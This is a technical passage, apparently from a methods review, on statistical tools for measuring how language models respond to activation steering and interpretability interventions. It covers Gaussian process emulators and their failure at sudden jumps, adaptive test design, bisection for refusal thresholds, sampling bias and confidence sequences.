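The researcher calculates the first-order index by averaging the output over all other variables at each value of w_j, then measuring how much that average varies. The total index, which CRAFT used to rank concepts, also includes every interaction involving the variable. In the made-up network that fails when the inserted value u exceeds 0.8 and the prompt feature c exceeds 0.75, let Y be 1 where the network fails and 0 elsewhere. The first-order index is 0.21 for u and 0.16 for c. The remaining 0.63 comes from their interaction, so a study that varied only one of them would miss most of the pattern.

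Computing these indices takes many thousands of evaluations, which an emulator can run in seconds. But the indices are calculated from the emulator's predictions, so any errors in those predictions carry over. If the emulator has smoothed out the failing corner, the interaction will be missing from the indices too.

### How error depends on spacing and smoothness

A theorem that Deng and colleagues review relates an emulator's worst error to the fill distance h, when the outputs have no noise and h is small enough:

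$$\max_w |r(w) - \mu(w)| \le C\,h^{q}\,\lVert r\rVert$$

Here r is the true response, ‖r‖ measures its roughness, C is a constant that doesn't depend on where the tests are, and q depends on the smoothness of the kernel. For the Matérn kernels, another common family, q equals their smoothness setting ν. A response suited to ν = 1/2 is continuous but jagged, while one suited to ν = 5/2 bends gradually. Halving the fill distance divides the bound by 5.7 when ν is 5/2, but only by 1.4 when ν is 1/2. In three variables, halving the fill distance takes about eight times as many tests.

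The theorem gives a rate of improvement but no usable bound on the error, because nobody can measure ‖r‖ from the tests. It also applies only if the response is as smooth as the kernel requires, so it guarantees nothing about a response that jumps.

Assuming too much smoothness can be costly. Deng and colleagues describe a second result, for responses that are themselves random draws from a Matérn process. If the assumed smoothness is no greater than the true smoothness, the bound depends on the spacing only through the fill distance. If it is greater, the bound gains an extra factor

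$$\left(\frac{h}{h_{\text{sep}}/2}\right)^{\hat\nu - \nu}$$

where h_sep is the distance between the two closest tests, ν̂ is the assumed smoothness and ν is the true one. Suppose the fill distance is 0.2 and a researcher assumes 5/2 when the truth is 1/2. With the closest tests 0.2 apart, the factor is 4. With one pair only 0.02 apart, it is 400. Close pairs help to estimate the length-scale, but they are safest with a kernel that assumes little smoothness.

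### Jumps between the tests

With fixed kernel settings, s²(w) depends on the positions of the tests but not on their outputs. In the two-test example, the standard deviation at the midpoint would still be 0.59 if the outputs had been 0 and 0, or 0 and 100. A jump in the output that no test has sampled therefore does not raise the stated uncertainty.

Suppose a researcher steers a model towards refusal at strengths 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the refusal rates are 0, 0, 1 and 1. With a squared-exponential kernel, a length-scale of 1, a prior mean of 0 and a prior variance of 1, the emulator predicts a rate of 0.48 at strength 1.5, with a standard deviation of 0.10 (95% interval 0.29 to 0.68). If the model switches from never refusing to always refusing at strength 1.7, the true rate at 1.5 is 0, nearly five standard deviations below the prediction. The emulator also predicts 1.19 at strength 2.5,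 which is impossible for a rate.

Now suppose all four rates are 0. The prediction at 1.5 becomes 0, and the standard deviation is still 0.10. If the model refuses only between strengths 1.3 and 1.7, the emulator gives an interval of −0.20 to 0.20 at 1.5, but the true rate there is 1.

Estimating τ from the results brings the outputs back into the uncertainty, but in an unhelpful way. With a prior mean of 0 and n noise-free tests, the maximum-likelihood estimate is

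$$\hat\tau^2 = \frac{y^{\top}C^{-1}y}{n}$$

where C is K divided by τ². If every measured error is exactly 0, the estimate is 0, and so is the stated uncertainty at every point in the region. An explanation that passes all of its first few tests would then seem certain to hold everywhere. Researchers can avoid this by setting a minimum value for τ, based on how much the output could plausibly vary.

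Estimating the length-scale helps once a test has landed near a jump, but a single length-scale applies everywhere, so it is either too short for the flat parts or too long for the jump. *Chapter 9 GP Fidelity and Scale* illustrates this with a surface that is bumpy in one quarter and flat in the other three. The ordinary emulator's uncertainty was higher wherever tests were scarce, but did not reflect that the bumpy quarter was harder to predict. This is the main obstacle to using emulators on language models, because their responses to steering often have both flat stretches and sharp changes.

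### Models that allow for jumps

The simplest precaution is to assume less smoothness. The table shows the prediction at strength 1.5 in the refusal example, where the measured rates are 0, 0, 1 and 1.

| Kernel | Length-scale | Prediction | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared-exponential | 1 | 0.48 | 0.10 |
| Matérn, ν = 1/2 | 1 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| Squared-exponential | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.94 |

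Either change makes the interval wide enough to include both 0 and 1. But either one also widens the intervals everywhere else, including where the response really is flat, so the researcher needs more tests to support any claim.

A treed Gaussian process divides the region into boxes and fits a separate emulator in each, so length-scale and noise can differ between boxes. It averages over many possible divisions because the tests rarely show exactly where a boundary lies. *Chapter 9 GP Fidelity and Scale* applies it to data from a motorcycle rider's helmet in an impact, where acceleration is flat at first and then changes abruptly. An ordinary Gaussian process gave a smooth curve but poor intervals. The treed version fitted both parts well and showed uncertainty about when the change began. On the surface with one bumpy quarter, it correctly gave that quarter the highest uncertainty, even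 though tests were denser there.

The boxes have sides parallel to the variables' axes, so they suit a jump that always happens at the same strength, or the made-up network's failing corner. If the strength at which the model starts refusing rises steadily with prompt length, the boundary is diagonal, and the tree needs many small boxes to follow it.

A classifier can follow such a boundary more easily. The researcher labels each test by its regime, such as "refuses" and "complies", and fits a classifier that gives the probability π of the first regime at every point. A separate emulator then predicts the output within each regime. If those two emulators have means μ₁ and μ₂ and standard deviations s₁ and s₂, the combined variance is

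$$\pi s_1^2 + (1-\pi)s_2^2 + \pi(1-\pi)(\mu_1 - \mu_2)^2$$

Suppose that at strength 1.5 in the refusal example, π is 0.5, the two means are 1 and 0, and both standard deviations are 0.05. The combined standard deviation is then 0.50, five times the smooth emulator's. The classifier also shows that the output will probably be near 0 or near 1, whereas the smooth emulator predicted a value near one half. Using a classifier is the better choice when the regimes are easy to recognise from the outputs, as coherent and incoherent text are.

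Some jumps come from the score rather than the network. If a test scores 1 when the right answer is the most likely one, the score jumps when that answer's logit crosses the highest other logit, even if both change gradually. The researcher can instead emulate the logit difference, then apply the threshold to the predictions.

The prior mean could also come from theory. Instead of a constant, it could be the S-shaped curve that Taimeskhanov and colleagues derived for the probability of a steered concept. The Gaussian process would then model only departures from the curve, which are likely to be smaller and smoother than the response itself.

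All of these models need at least one test on each side of the jump. None of them can reveal the narrow window of refusals between strengths 1.3 and 1.7 if every test falls outside it.

### Checking the emulator on held-out tests

The most direct check on an emulator is to compare its predictions with runs that were not used to fit it. These held-out runs should be new random draws from the region, because runs set aside from the original design would share its gaps and could miss the same jump. If the study uses several values per prompt, the researcher should hold out whole prompts. Otherwise the emulator can do well on a held-out run just by repeating the results of nearby runs on the same prompt.

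The first check is coverage, the share of held-out results that fall inside their intervals. With 50 tests and 95% intervals, about two or three results should fall outside. If the intervals were correct, seven or more would fall outside only about 1% of the time, so seven or more misses would be good evidence that the intervals are too narrow.

An emulator can have the correct overall coverage even when its misses are concentrated in one part of the region. In the made-up network, the failing corner covers 5% of the region, so an emulator that is accurate everywhere except there has a coverage of exactly 95%. Plotting the misses against each variable would show that they all have high u and high c.

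Coverage also treats each error separately, although errors at neighbouring points should be similar. *Chapter 5 Gaussian Process Regression* uses the Mahalanobis distance, which takes this into account:

$$D^2 = (y - \mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(y - \mu)$$

Here y holds the held-out results, μ the emulator's predictions of them and Σ the covariances between those predictions. If the emulator's uncertainty is right, D² equals the number of held-out tests on average. Suppose two neighbouring predictions each have a standard deviation of 0.1 and a correlation of 0.9, and the actual errors are +0.1 and −0.1. Each error is one standard deviation, so both results fall inside their intervals. But D² is 20, when the expected value is 2, because errors at such highly correlated points rarely have opposite signs and this size. A likely cause is a jump in the true outcome between the two points.

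If a researcher changes the kernel because of a problem found in the held-out tests, those tests are no longer an independent check, so the new emulator needs fresh ones.

### Prompts as features or as random effects

One of the two main ways to include prompts in the emulator is to describe each prompt by a few numbers, such as its length, its formality or the main components of its activation, and give each number its own length-scale in the kernel. The emulator can then predict the response on a new prompt from the responses on similar ones. This works only if prompts with similar numbers have similar responses.

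The other way is to treat the tested prompts as a random sample and give each its own curve:

$$r_i(z) = m(z) + g_i(z)$$

Here m is the average response at intervention value z, and g_i is prompt i's deviation from that average. Both are Gaussian processes, and g_i has standard deviation τ_g. Fitting this model requires no description of the prompts, but each prompt must be tested at several intervention values to separate its deviation from noise.

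With random effects, a researcher can distinguish the claim that the average effect is positive from the claim that the effect on a new prompt will be positive, which people often confuse. Suppose the average effect is 0.2, τ_g is 0.3, and the researcher has measured 20 prompts very precisely. The standard error of the average effect is 0.3/√20 = 0.07, so the average is clearly positive. For a new prompt, the standard deviation is 0.31, so the effect will be negative on about 25% of prompts.

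It is usually best to use features and a random effect together, so that the random effect captures the variation between prompts that the features don't explain. If adding a feature makes τ_g much smaller, that feature explains much of the difference between prompts. Prompts that share a template also need a random effect for the template, since they may all deviate in the same way.

Random effects work poorly when the response to each prompt jumps at a different strength, because the deviations are then far from normally distributed. A better approach is to model the strength at which the jump occurs directly, as a number that varies with the prompt. Evidence from steering supports this approach. When Finlayson and colleagues set the strength separately for each activation, the advantage over a fixed strength was larger on kinds of token absent from the tuning data.

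### How many variables are practical

An emulator can predict well only where some test lies within about one length-scale. If every variable runs from 0 to 1, the volume of the region sets a minimum number of tests for this:

| Variables | Length-scale 0.5 | Length-scale 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 5 | 7 | about 600 |
| 10 | about 400 | about 3.8 million |
| 20 | about 41 million | about 4 × 10¹⁵ |

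Real designs need more than these minimums. With a few hundred to a few thousand tests, about five variables are practical if the response is moderately curved, and ten are possible if it is very smooth or most of the variables have little effect. A variable that doesn't affect the output gets a very long length-scale and effectively drops out of the kernel.

mogp-emulator recommends finding such variables before the main experiment. Its protocol begins with one run at central values, followed by a small screening experiment to identify the variables that matter. The main experiment then varies only those, and a final set of runs checks the emulator.

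Computing time also limits how many tests an emulator can use, because it grows with the cube of their number. *Chapter 9 GP Fidelity and Scale* reports that decomposing the matrix for 2,000 tests took about one second, and fitting can require hundreds of decompositions. With 20,000 tests, each decomposition would take about 17 minutes. Dividing the region helps here too, since two emulators with 1,000 tests each take a quarter as long in total as one with 2,000.

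### Emulators fitted to steering results

Most steering studies don't use an emulator. According to *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (2026), researchers typically choose layers and strengths through manual sweeps. For example, *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) tried nine strengths from −2 to 2 for one steering method and 14 from −2 to 24 for three others, then kept the best. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) shortens the search over layers with a geometric score that measures how well a layer's activations separate the two groups of training examples. On multiple-choice questions, steering at the three layers with the highest scores recovered a median of 97% of the best achievable gain. The score predicts which layers are worth testing, but not how the output will change with strength.

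Two studies fitted Gaussian processes to steering results, both to find the best combination of directions. In *Steer2Adapt*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2026) combined five directions, such as the "Big Five" personality traits for reasoning tasks, each with a coefficient between −2 and 2. They first tested 50 sets of coefficients from a Sobol sequence, which spreads points evenly across the range, and fitted an emulator with a Matérn kernel (ν = 5/2) to the results. They then chose 350 more sets one at a time, each time picking the set with the greatest expected improvement, under the emulator, over the best result so far. Across nine tasks and three models, the combinations they found improved performance by 8.2% on average. On a coding task, Llama-3.1-8B's score rose from 59.1 to 72.3.

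This is good evidence that an emulator can guide a search over steering coefficients, but not that the emulator was accurate across the region. Even if all 400 points had been spread evenly, some combination of coefficients would have been at least 0.87 units from the nearest one tested. The search instead concentrated the points around good results, so an average over the 400 results would also overstate the typical effect.

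Their objective would also be hard to map. It rewards higher log-probabilities on questions the model initially got wrong, typically by 1 to 3 points for each corrected error. It subtracts 20 points when a correct answer becomes wrong and 10 when the model's confidence in a correct answer falls by more than a small tolerance. A tiny change in one coefficient can therefore lower the objective by 10 points or more, which a smooth kernel represents badly. To map the whole region, it would be better to emulate the log-probabilities and calculate the penalties from the predictions.

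In *Sparse Activation Editing for Reliable Instruction Following in Narratives*, Zhao, Cao and colleagues (2025) searched for the best coefficient for each of 30 sparse-autoencoder features. They used a squared-exponential kernel and ten random starting points, and ran each query only once because they used greedy decoding. The language model graded its own answers on whether they followed the instruction, whether they avoided needless refusals, and their quality. In Llama-3.1-8B, the edited model followed instructions in 86.0% of cases, compared with 77.3% when they added a fixed offset to the same features and 78.0% with a search method that uses no emulator. In Gemma-2-2B, the corresponding figures were 53.3%, 21.0% and 41.3%.

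The kernel had a separate length-scale for each coefficient, so the first fit had to estimate 30 length-scales from ten results, which is far too few. A search can recover from a poor early emulator because each new test corrects the emulator in the areas the search is moving toward. But a claim about the whole region also depends on predictions in places the search never tests, where errors can remain.

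Using an emulator to estimate average effects, failure shares or Sobol indices over a region of interventions is therefore a method borrowed from computer simulation. The first applications should use two or three directions and a smooth output such as a logit difference. A researcher can then run thousands of held-out interventions and measure how often the emulator's intervals contain the actual output.

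## Choosing the next test from the results so far

An emulator's predictions are more certain for some interventions than for others, and a researcher can use this to choose which intervention to run next. In a sequential design, earlier results guide the choice of later tests, so a study can run few tests where the output is flat and many where it changes.

### The loop

*Chapter 6 Model-based Design for GPs* sets out the usual procedure:

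1. Run a small space-filling design, such as a Latin hypercube.
2. Fit the emulator, including its length-scales and noise.
3. Score the candidate tests with a rule that reflects the purpose of the study, and choose the one with the highest score.
4. Run that test.
5. Add the result to the data and return to step 2, unless a stopping condition holds.

For a language model, each candidate pairs a prompt from the pool with an intervention value. The simplest rule is to stop after a fixed number of runs. Another is to stop when the score in step 3 levels off. In the chapter's example, which grew from 12 runs to 100, the emulator's largest variance and its actual error on new points levelled off at about the same time. But the variance is only a rough guide, because it can jump whenever a new result changes the fitted settings.

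### Reducing uncertainty across the region

The simplest rule tests the point where the emulator is least certain:

$$w_{\text{next}} = \arg\max_{w}\ s^2(w)$$

where s²(w) is the predictive variance at point w. This rule sends many tests to the edges of the region, since a point on the edge has neighbours on only one side. Edge tests reveal little about the interior, where most of the region lies.

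A better rule for mapping the region chooses the test that most reduces the average variance. If σ² is the noise variance and s(w′, w) is the covariance between the predictions at w′ and w, the expected drop is

$$\Delta(w) = \frac{1}{\mathrm{Vol}(\Omega)}\int_{\Omega}\frac{s(w', w)^2}{s^2(w) + \sigma^2}\,dw'$$

In this example, strengths range from 0 to 1, and there has been one noise-free test, at 0.5. The kernel is Matérn with ν = 1/2, a length-scale of 0.5 and a prior variance of 1. The variance is greatest at the two ends, so the first rule tests 0 or 1, which lowers the average variance from 0.57 to 0.44. The second rule tests about 0.15 or 0.85, which lowers the average from 0.57 to 0.40.

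In the chapter's example, the two rules ended with similar prediction errors, but the average-variance rule reached them sooner. *Sequential Design with Mutual Information for Computer Experiments (MICE)* (2014) also reports that this rule tends to give better predictions overall but requires more computation. The extra computation is trivial when each test takes ten seconds of text generation and grading.

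The variance depends on the outputs only through the fitted kernel settings. If a researcher fixed those settings, they could work out the whole sequence of tests before running any of them, and the sequence would be another space-filling design. This makes it easy to choose a batch of tests to run in parallel, but it also means these rules don't concentrate tests around a failure.

### Finding where a claim starts to fail

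If the claim tolerates errors up to ε, the useful question is where the error crosses ε. Statisticians call this level-set or contour estimation. One well-known rule, the straddle heuristic, favours points that are both uncertain and close to the boundary. For an emulator of the signed error with mean μ and standard deviation s, it becomes

$$a(w) = 1.96\,s(w) - \big|\,|\mu(w)| - \varepsilon\,\big|$$

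The score is positive when the 95% interval at w includes the nearest boundary. Once the score is negative everywhere, the emulator's interval at every point lies entirely on one side of the nearest boundary, so this is a natural place to stop testing.

A simpler rule, testing wherever the chance of failure is closest to 50%, can choose a point where the error is already known almost exactly. For example, with a tolerance of 0.1, one point might have a predicted error of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.001, and another a predicted error of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The chance of failure is 50% at the first point and about 81% at the second, so the simpler rule tests the first. The straddle scores are 0.002 and 0.24, so the straddle rule tests the second.

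### Hunting for the worst failure

A safety study may need the largest error anywhere, not a map of all of them. Rules for finding a maximum suit this purpose. The most common, which *Steer2Adapt* used for steering coefficients, is expected improvement, the average amount by which a new result would exceed the largest one so far, m, counting results below m as zero:

$$\mathrm{EI}(w) = (\mu(w) - m)\,\Phi(u) + s(w)\,\varphi(u), \qquad u = \frac{\mu(w) - m}{s(w)}$$

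Here φ is the standard normal density. To find errors in both directions, the researcher runs the search once for the largest positive error and once for the largest negative one.

If the worst error so far is 0.5, a point with a predicted error of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.05 has an expected improvement of 0.004. A point with a predicted error of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.3 has an expected improvement of 0.013, so the search tests the less certain point first.

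The same rule is poorly suited to mapping where the claim fails. If an area has a predicted error of 0.12 with a standard deviation of 0.05, the emulator's prediction leaves unclear whether the claim fails there, but an error above 0.5 is almost impossible. The expected improvement is practically zero, so the search may never test that area, even if it covers half the region.

### Locating a jump by bisection

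With one variable and one jump, a researcher doesn't need an emulator. Fifty even steps between 0 and 1 locate the jump to within 0.02 and take 51 runs. Bisection tests both ends, then repeatedly tests the middle of the interval that contains the jump. After k such tests the interval has width

$$2^{-k}$$

so six of them reach 0.016, for a total of eight runs. If the model starts refusing at strength 0.37, the tests are 0.5 (refuses), 0.25 (complies), 0.375 (refuses), 0.3125, 0.344 and 0.359 (all comply). The jump is therefore between 0.359 and 0.375. Doing this separately on 100 prompts takes 800 runs instead of 5,100, which makes it practical to measure how the jump varies between prompts.

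Bisection is less reliable when the text is sampled, because one misleading result sends every later test into the wrong half. If each test has a 5% chance of giving a misleading result, 26% of six-step searches go wrong. Running each step three times and taking the majority result cuts this to about 4%.

Bisection also assumes there is only one jump. Suppose the model refuses only between strengths 0.32 and 0.47. It complies at 0, 0.5 and 1, so the first three tests show no change. The error is harder to notice if the model also refuses above 0.8. The two ends now differ, and because the model complies at 0.5, the search moves to the upper half. Bisection then finds the jump at 0.8 and gives no sign of the jumps at 0.32 and 0.47.

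Starting with evenly spaced tests guards against this. Of eleven tests at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on, at least one must fall inside the refusal window, because the window is 0.15 wide and the tests are only 0.1 apart. The model refuses at 0.4 and complies at 0.3 and 0.5. Three bisections in each gap then locate both jumps to within 0.0125, for a total of 17 runs. The eleven initial tests would miss a window 0.04 wide about 60% of the time, so their spacing limits how narrow a window the method can reliably find.

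Steering strength routinely has two boundaries, one below which steering is too weak and one above which it is too strong. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) steered three language models towards 150 concepts on 50 prompts, at up to 45 strengths, and had another model label 1.4 million answers. An answer was "under-steered" if it lacked the concept, "over-steered" if it no longer addressed the prompt coherently, and a success otherwise. As strength rose, the share of successes rose and then fell. Overall success rates were 11% to 23%, depending on the model and the method, so a search that records only success or failure will often find failure at low, middle and high strengths.

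Keeping all three labels solves much of this problem. If strength 0 under-steers and strength 16 over-steers, any successful strengths lie between them. The researcher can then bisect for the point where under-steering stops and separately for the point where over-steering starts. This works when each boundary occurs only once. In the totals over all prompts, under-steering only fell as strength increased and over-steering only rose, but a single prompt may not follow this pattern.

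Fan and colleagues also reduced the computation required for each test by training a classifier to predict the label from the model's internal states during the first six tokens, with and without steering. On concepts absent from its training data, the classifier reached a macro-F1 of about 0.7, where 1 is perfect. Using it to guide the search for a steering strength gave nearly optimal results with a small fraction of the usual computation for generation. At that accuracy, the classifier is good for narrowing the range, but the final tests on each side of a boundary should use complete answers.

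### How the loop goes wrong

A sequential search can reinforce early errors. The response in *Chapter 6 Model-based Design for GPs* has bumps in one quarter of the square and is nearly zero elsewhere. With an unlucky set of 12 starting runs, the fitted emulator models the bumps as noise and has a length-scale that is much too long. Its variance is then highest at the edges, so the greatest-variance rule selects tests there. Those tests return values near zero, which fit the mistaken emulator well, and the search may never return to the interior.

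The chapter prevents this by capping the length-scale until the design has 25 runs. Other remedies are a larger starting design, starting points with more varied distances between them, and the average-variance rule. For interventions on a network, another useful check is to refit the emulator with a much shorter length-scale every few rounds and see whether the next test changes. If it does, the choice depends on an assumption about the length-scale that the data haven't yet confirmed.

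Some searches are designed to settle on one region. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026), the first stage tries whole-number strengths from 1 to 5 at two layers, using five questions. The second stage tests steps of 0.1 within 0.5 of the best strength, at the best layer only. The search ends early if a setting scores at least 90 for the trait and 75 for coherence. This is a sensible way to tune a vector, but it provides little evidence about other strengths because the second stage never returns to them.

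A search can also be limited by its first prompts. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) chose its range of strengths from a fine sweep on a few prompts, steering a block of middle layers. It then used the same range for seven arrangements of layers, from a single layer to all of them. A range that suits a small block may be too weak for one layer and too strong for the whole network. Reusing the first prompts causes a similar problem, because testing more strengths on them can't reveal a failure that occurs only on other prompts. Each round therefore needs new prompts.

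### Reserving tests for the rest of the region

The most dependable safeguard is to choose a fixed share of the tests without looking at the results. If these are random draws, their chance of finding a failure doesn't depend on what the emulator predicts. For 200 tests in total, the table gives the chance that the random ones all miss a failure covering 5% or 1% of the region:

| Share chosen at random | Misses a 5% failure | Misses a 1% failure | Tests left for the rule |
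|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | No guarantee | No guarantee | 200 |
| 20% | 13% | 67% | 160 |
| 50% | 0.6% | 37% | 100 |
| 100% | Under 0.01% | 13% | 0 |

Reserving half the tests is reasonable at first, when the emulator is least reliable. A study could lower that share to a fifth once the emulator predicts held-out tests well, but a share of zero would remove the only protection that doesn't depend on the emulator. Spreading the reserved tests with a randomised Latin hypercube usually improves on these figures.

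### Spreading the outputs

Outputs can be bunched together even when the inputs are evenly spaced. Suppose the refusal rate at strength z is 1/(1 + e^{−20(z − 0.5)}), which is nearly flat except around 0.5. Of ten evenly spaced strengths from 0.05 to 0.95, only two give refusal rates between 10% and 90%. If the researcher could choose strengths that give rates of 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%, eight of the ten would be in that range.

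Wang, Generale and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential Designs for Filling Output Spaces*, developed a method for choosing inputs whose outputs fill the output space when the response is not known in advance. The method finds the input whose measured output lies next to the largest gap among the outputs. It then considers the points that are closer to that input than to any other tested input, and tests the one farthest from that input. It repeats this until the largest gap is small enough or the runs are used up.

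This greedy version can get stuck. In one test function, 99.84% of the input square gave almost identical outputs, and the search still hadn't covered the outputs after 300 tests. A second version scores inputs by the expected improvement in the size of the gap, and treats inputs far from any test as more uncertain. It explored more widely and covered the outputs reasonably well, also with 300 tests.

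The method also works when the output is a set of features instead of a final result. Wang and colleagues selected 150 designs for a ceramic material from 3,125 candidates to fill a space of three features. Their selection left smaller gaps in that space (a fill distance of 0.67) than spreading out the design parameters did (3.43). A researcher could use the same approach to vary the wording, length and topic of prompts until their activations cover the region of interest. But the advantage over ordinary space-filling designs shrank as the number of adjustable inputs rose from 4 to 12, so the method is most promising when there are few of them.

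If no strength gives a refusal rate between 0 and 1, the gap in the outputs never closes, and the search can keep testing strengths on both sides of the point where the rate jumps. Setting a minimum distance between tested strengths prevents this.

### Adaptive experiments on brains and networks

Neuroscientists face a similar problem when they stimulate chosen neurons with light and record how others respond. *Active learning of neural population dynamics using two-photon holographic optogenetics* (Wagenmaker, Mi and colleagues, 2024) uses recordings of 500 to 700 neurons in mouse motor cortex. Each recording had about 2,000 trials and used 100 patterns that each stimulated 10 to 20 neurons. The paper models the total response to a pattern u as Hu, where the matrix H holds the effect of each neuron on every other.

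The matrix H appeared to have low rank, meaning that a few patterns of activity explain most of it. A general matrix for 663 neurons has about 440,000 entries, but one of rank 35 can be described with about 45,000 numbers. Stimulation outside the directions that matter is then mostly wasted, so the method alternates between estimating those directions and choosing stimulation to measure them better.

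Wagenmaker and colleagues' theory favoured putting most of the stimulation into the estimated directions. In practice, they found that an equal split between targeted and evenly spread stimulation worked best, since early estimates can be wrong. In simulators fitted to the recordings, the method needed half to two-thirds as many trials as random or uniform stimulation on three of the four datasets. When they replayed real trials in an order chosen by the method, it cut the number of trials needed by up to half on some divisions of the data, but in the worst case it only matched random choice.

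Morra, Fouke and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal photostimulation selection for iterative activity maps*, used a rule closer to boundary search. For each stimulated target i and responding neuron j, they estimated the probability of a response, θ, and scored the pair by

$$A_{ij} = \big(1 - 2\,|\hat\theta_{ij} - 0.5|\big)\,\mathrm{Var}[\theta_{ij}]$$

The rule next tests the target with the highest total score over all responders. The variance term stops the rule from retesting pairs that are near 0.5 but well measured. With a uniform prior, a pair with 10 responses in 20 trials scores 0.011, while a pair with no responses in 2 trials scores 0.019.

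In a simulation with 24 targets, this rule came closer to the full map after a quarter of the trials than three alternatives did. Upper confidence bounds came second, testing every target in rotation third, and Thompson sampling last. Upper confidence bounds and Thompson sampling are both designed to find the option with the highest payoff, and Thompson sampling's result shows that such rules can map the targets less accurately than a rule that doesn't adapt to earlier results.

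In data from three larval zebrafish in which combinations of targets were stimulated, one version of the method had the lowest error of the four compared after only 5% of the trials. Each fish had 21 combinations with 12 trials each, so 5% is about 13 trials, too few to test every combination once. This version used a rule for choosing tests, a reconstruction method that assumes few strong connections, and predictions from activity recorded before the stimulation. Removing the predictions made it worse, but Morra and colleagues report no such loss from removing the rule, so much of the saving in trials probably came from prior knowledge. The comparison was a replay of existing data, not a live experiment.

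There is less evidence from artificial networks, and it is less encouraging. In *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?*, Tomaszewski (2026) intervened on pairs of components in a small network with a known structure and trained a model to predict the effects of untested interventions. As the number of pairs tested rose from 4 to 56, the average prediction error fell from 0.0335 to 0.0148, and the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects rose from 0.63 to 0.88. Choosing the pairs with an informed rule was no more efficient than choosing them at random.

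No study appears to have used a variance or boundary rule to map interventions on a language model's activations. The mouse results suggest that adaptive selection could cut the number of tests by up to half when the response has a simple structure, but Tomaszewski's result shows that this reduction isn't guaranteed. A first study should therefore run a random design of the same size alongside the adaptive one and compare their errors on held-out tests.

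### Why a plain average is biased

A boundary search runs more tests where failures are common. Suppose a researcher runs 50 random tests on the made-up network that fails in 5% of its region, and 50 more along the edge of the failing corner, where half fail. The expected number of failures is 2.5 + 25 = 27.5, so a plain average over the 100 tests gives an expected failure rate of 27.5% instead of 5%. A variance rule can cause a smaller bias by testing the edges of the region too often.

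The bias can arise even when no single test is biased. Suppose each test of an intervention has a 50% chance of failing, and the researcher runs a second test only on prompts where the first one failed. A prompt that passes the first test gets a failure rate of 0. A prompt that fails it gets 1 if the second test also fails and 0.5 if it passes, for an average of 0.75. The mean over prompts is 0.375 instead of 0.5, because a second test can only lower a prompt's failure rate.

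The 50 random tests in the made-up network still give an unbiased estimate on their own, so researchers should record how they chose each test. Reweighting can recover an unbiased average from all 100 tests if every point had a known, nonzero chance of selection.

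## Bounding the error and deciding when to stop

Four failures in 100 tests could come from an explanation that fails in 2% of cases or from one that fails in 9%. Certified Interventional Fidelity (CIF), Asiaee's framework for defining the estimand, also puts an interval around such results. It works for any score between 0 and 1, including agreement in interchange interventions and recovery in activation patching. Its guarantee depends on how the researcher draws the tests, so it holds without assumptions about how smoothly the network responds.

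### A fixed number of tests

In the simplest case, the researcher chooses the number of tests n beforehand, draws every input and intervention independently from the declared distributions, and averages the scores. Hoeffding's inequality then says that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$|\hat\theta_n - \theta| \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}, \qquad\text{so a half-width of } \varepsilon \text{ needs}\quad n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

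A 95% interval of ±0.05 requires 738 tests, and narrowing it to ±0.01 requires 18,445, because five times the precision takes 25 times as many tests.

The interval is wide because the formula uses only the range of the scores and has to cover the most variable case, in which half are 0 and half are 1. With 1,000 tests and a 5% failure rate, the formula gives ±4.3 percentage points, while the ordinary large-sample interval gives ±1.4. For pass-or-fail scores, an exact binomial interval is usually much narrower and just as rigorous.

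Tests that share a prompt aren't independent. If a study tests 20 intervention strengths on each of 50 prompts, the safe choice is to average the scores for each prompt and set n to 50. Pairs that share a base or source input aren't independent either. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) combined 1,000 base inputs with 1,000 source inputs to make a million pairs, but counted them as 1,000 independent samples when calculating their confidence.

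### Checking the results early

Researchers often look at the results after 100 tests, then after 500, and stop when the interval looks good. Each look raises the chance that at least one 95% interval misses the true value. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, calculated how often at least one of a series of repeated tests at the 5% level finds a difference between two equally good treatments. The rate is 5% with one look, 14% with five, 19% with ten and 37% with 100. With unlimited looks, a false difference is certain to appear.

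If the researcher plans the number of looks, a stricter threshold solves the problem. For ten looks, Pocock's threshold is about 1% at each. A confidence sequence needs no such plan, because all of its intervals are correct together with high probability:

$$P(\theta \in C_n \text{ for every } n \ge 1) \ge 1 - \delta$$

The researcher can then look after every test and stop at any point. Asiaee's simplest version divides the permitted error δ among all possible sample sizes:

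$$\delta_n = \frac{6\delta}{\pi^2 n^2}, \qquad b_n = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta_n)}{2n}}$$

Here b_n is the half-width after n tests. The δ_n add up to δ because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6. At 1,000 tests the half-width is 0.095, compared with 0.043 for the fixed interval, and reaching ±0.05 takes 4,172 tests instead of 738.

Much of this increase is avoidable. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) includes a formula that gives 0.065 at 1,000 tests. It also describes a sequence that stays less than twice as wide as the ordinary large-sample interval over a very large range of sample sizes.

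### Betting against a candidate value

A narrower kind of sequence comes from Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*. For every candidate value m of the true average, an imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and bets on each new score. After n tests, the gambler has

$$K_n(m) = \prod_{t=1}^{n}\big(1 + \lambda_t\,(Y_t - m)\big)$$

where Y_t is the score and λ_t is the bet, chosen before the score is known. If m is the true average, the bets are fair, and the chance that the money ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. A 95% sequence therefore rules out every m for which the money has reached 20.

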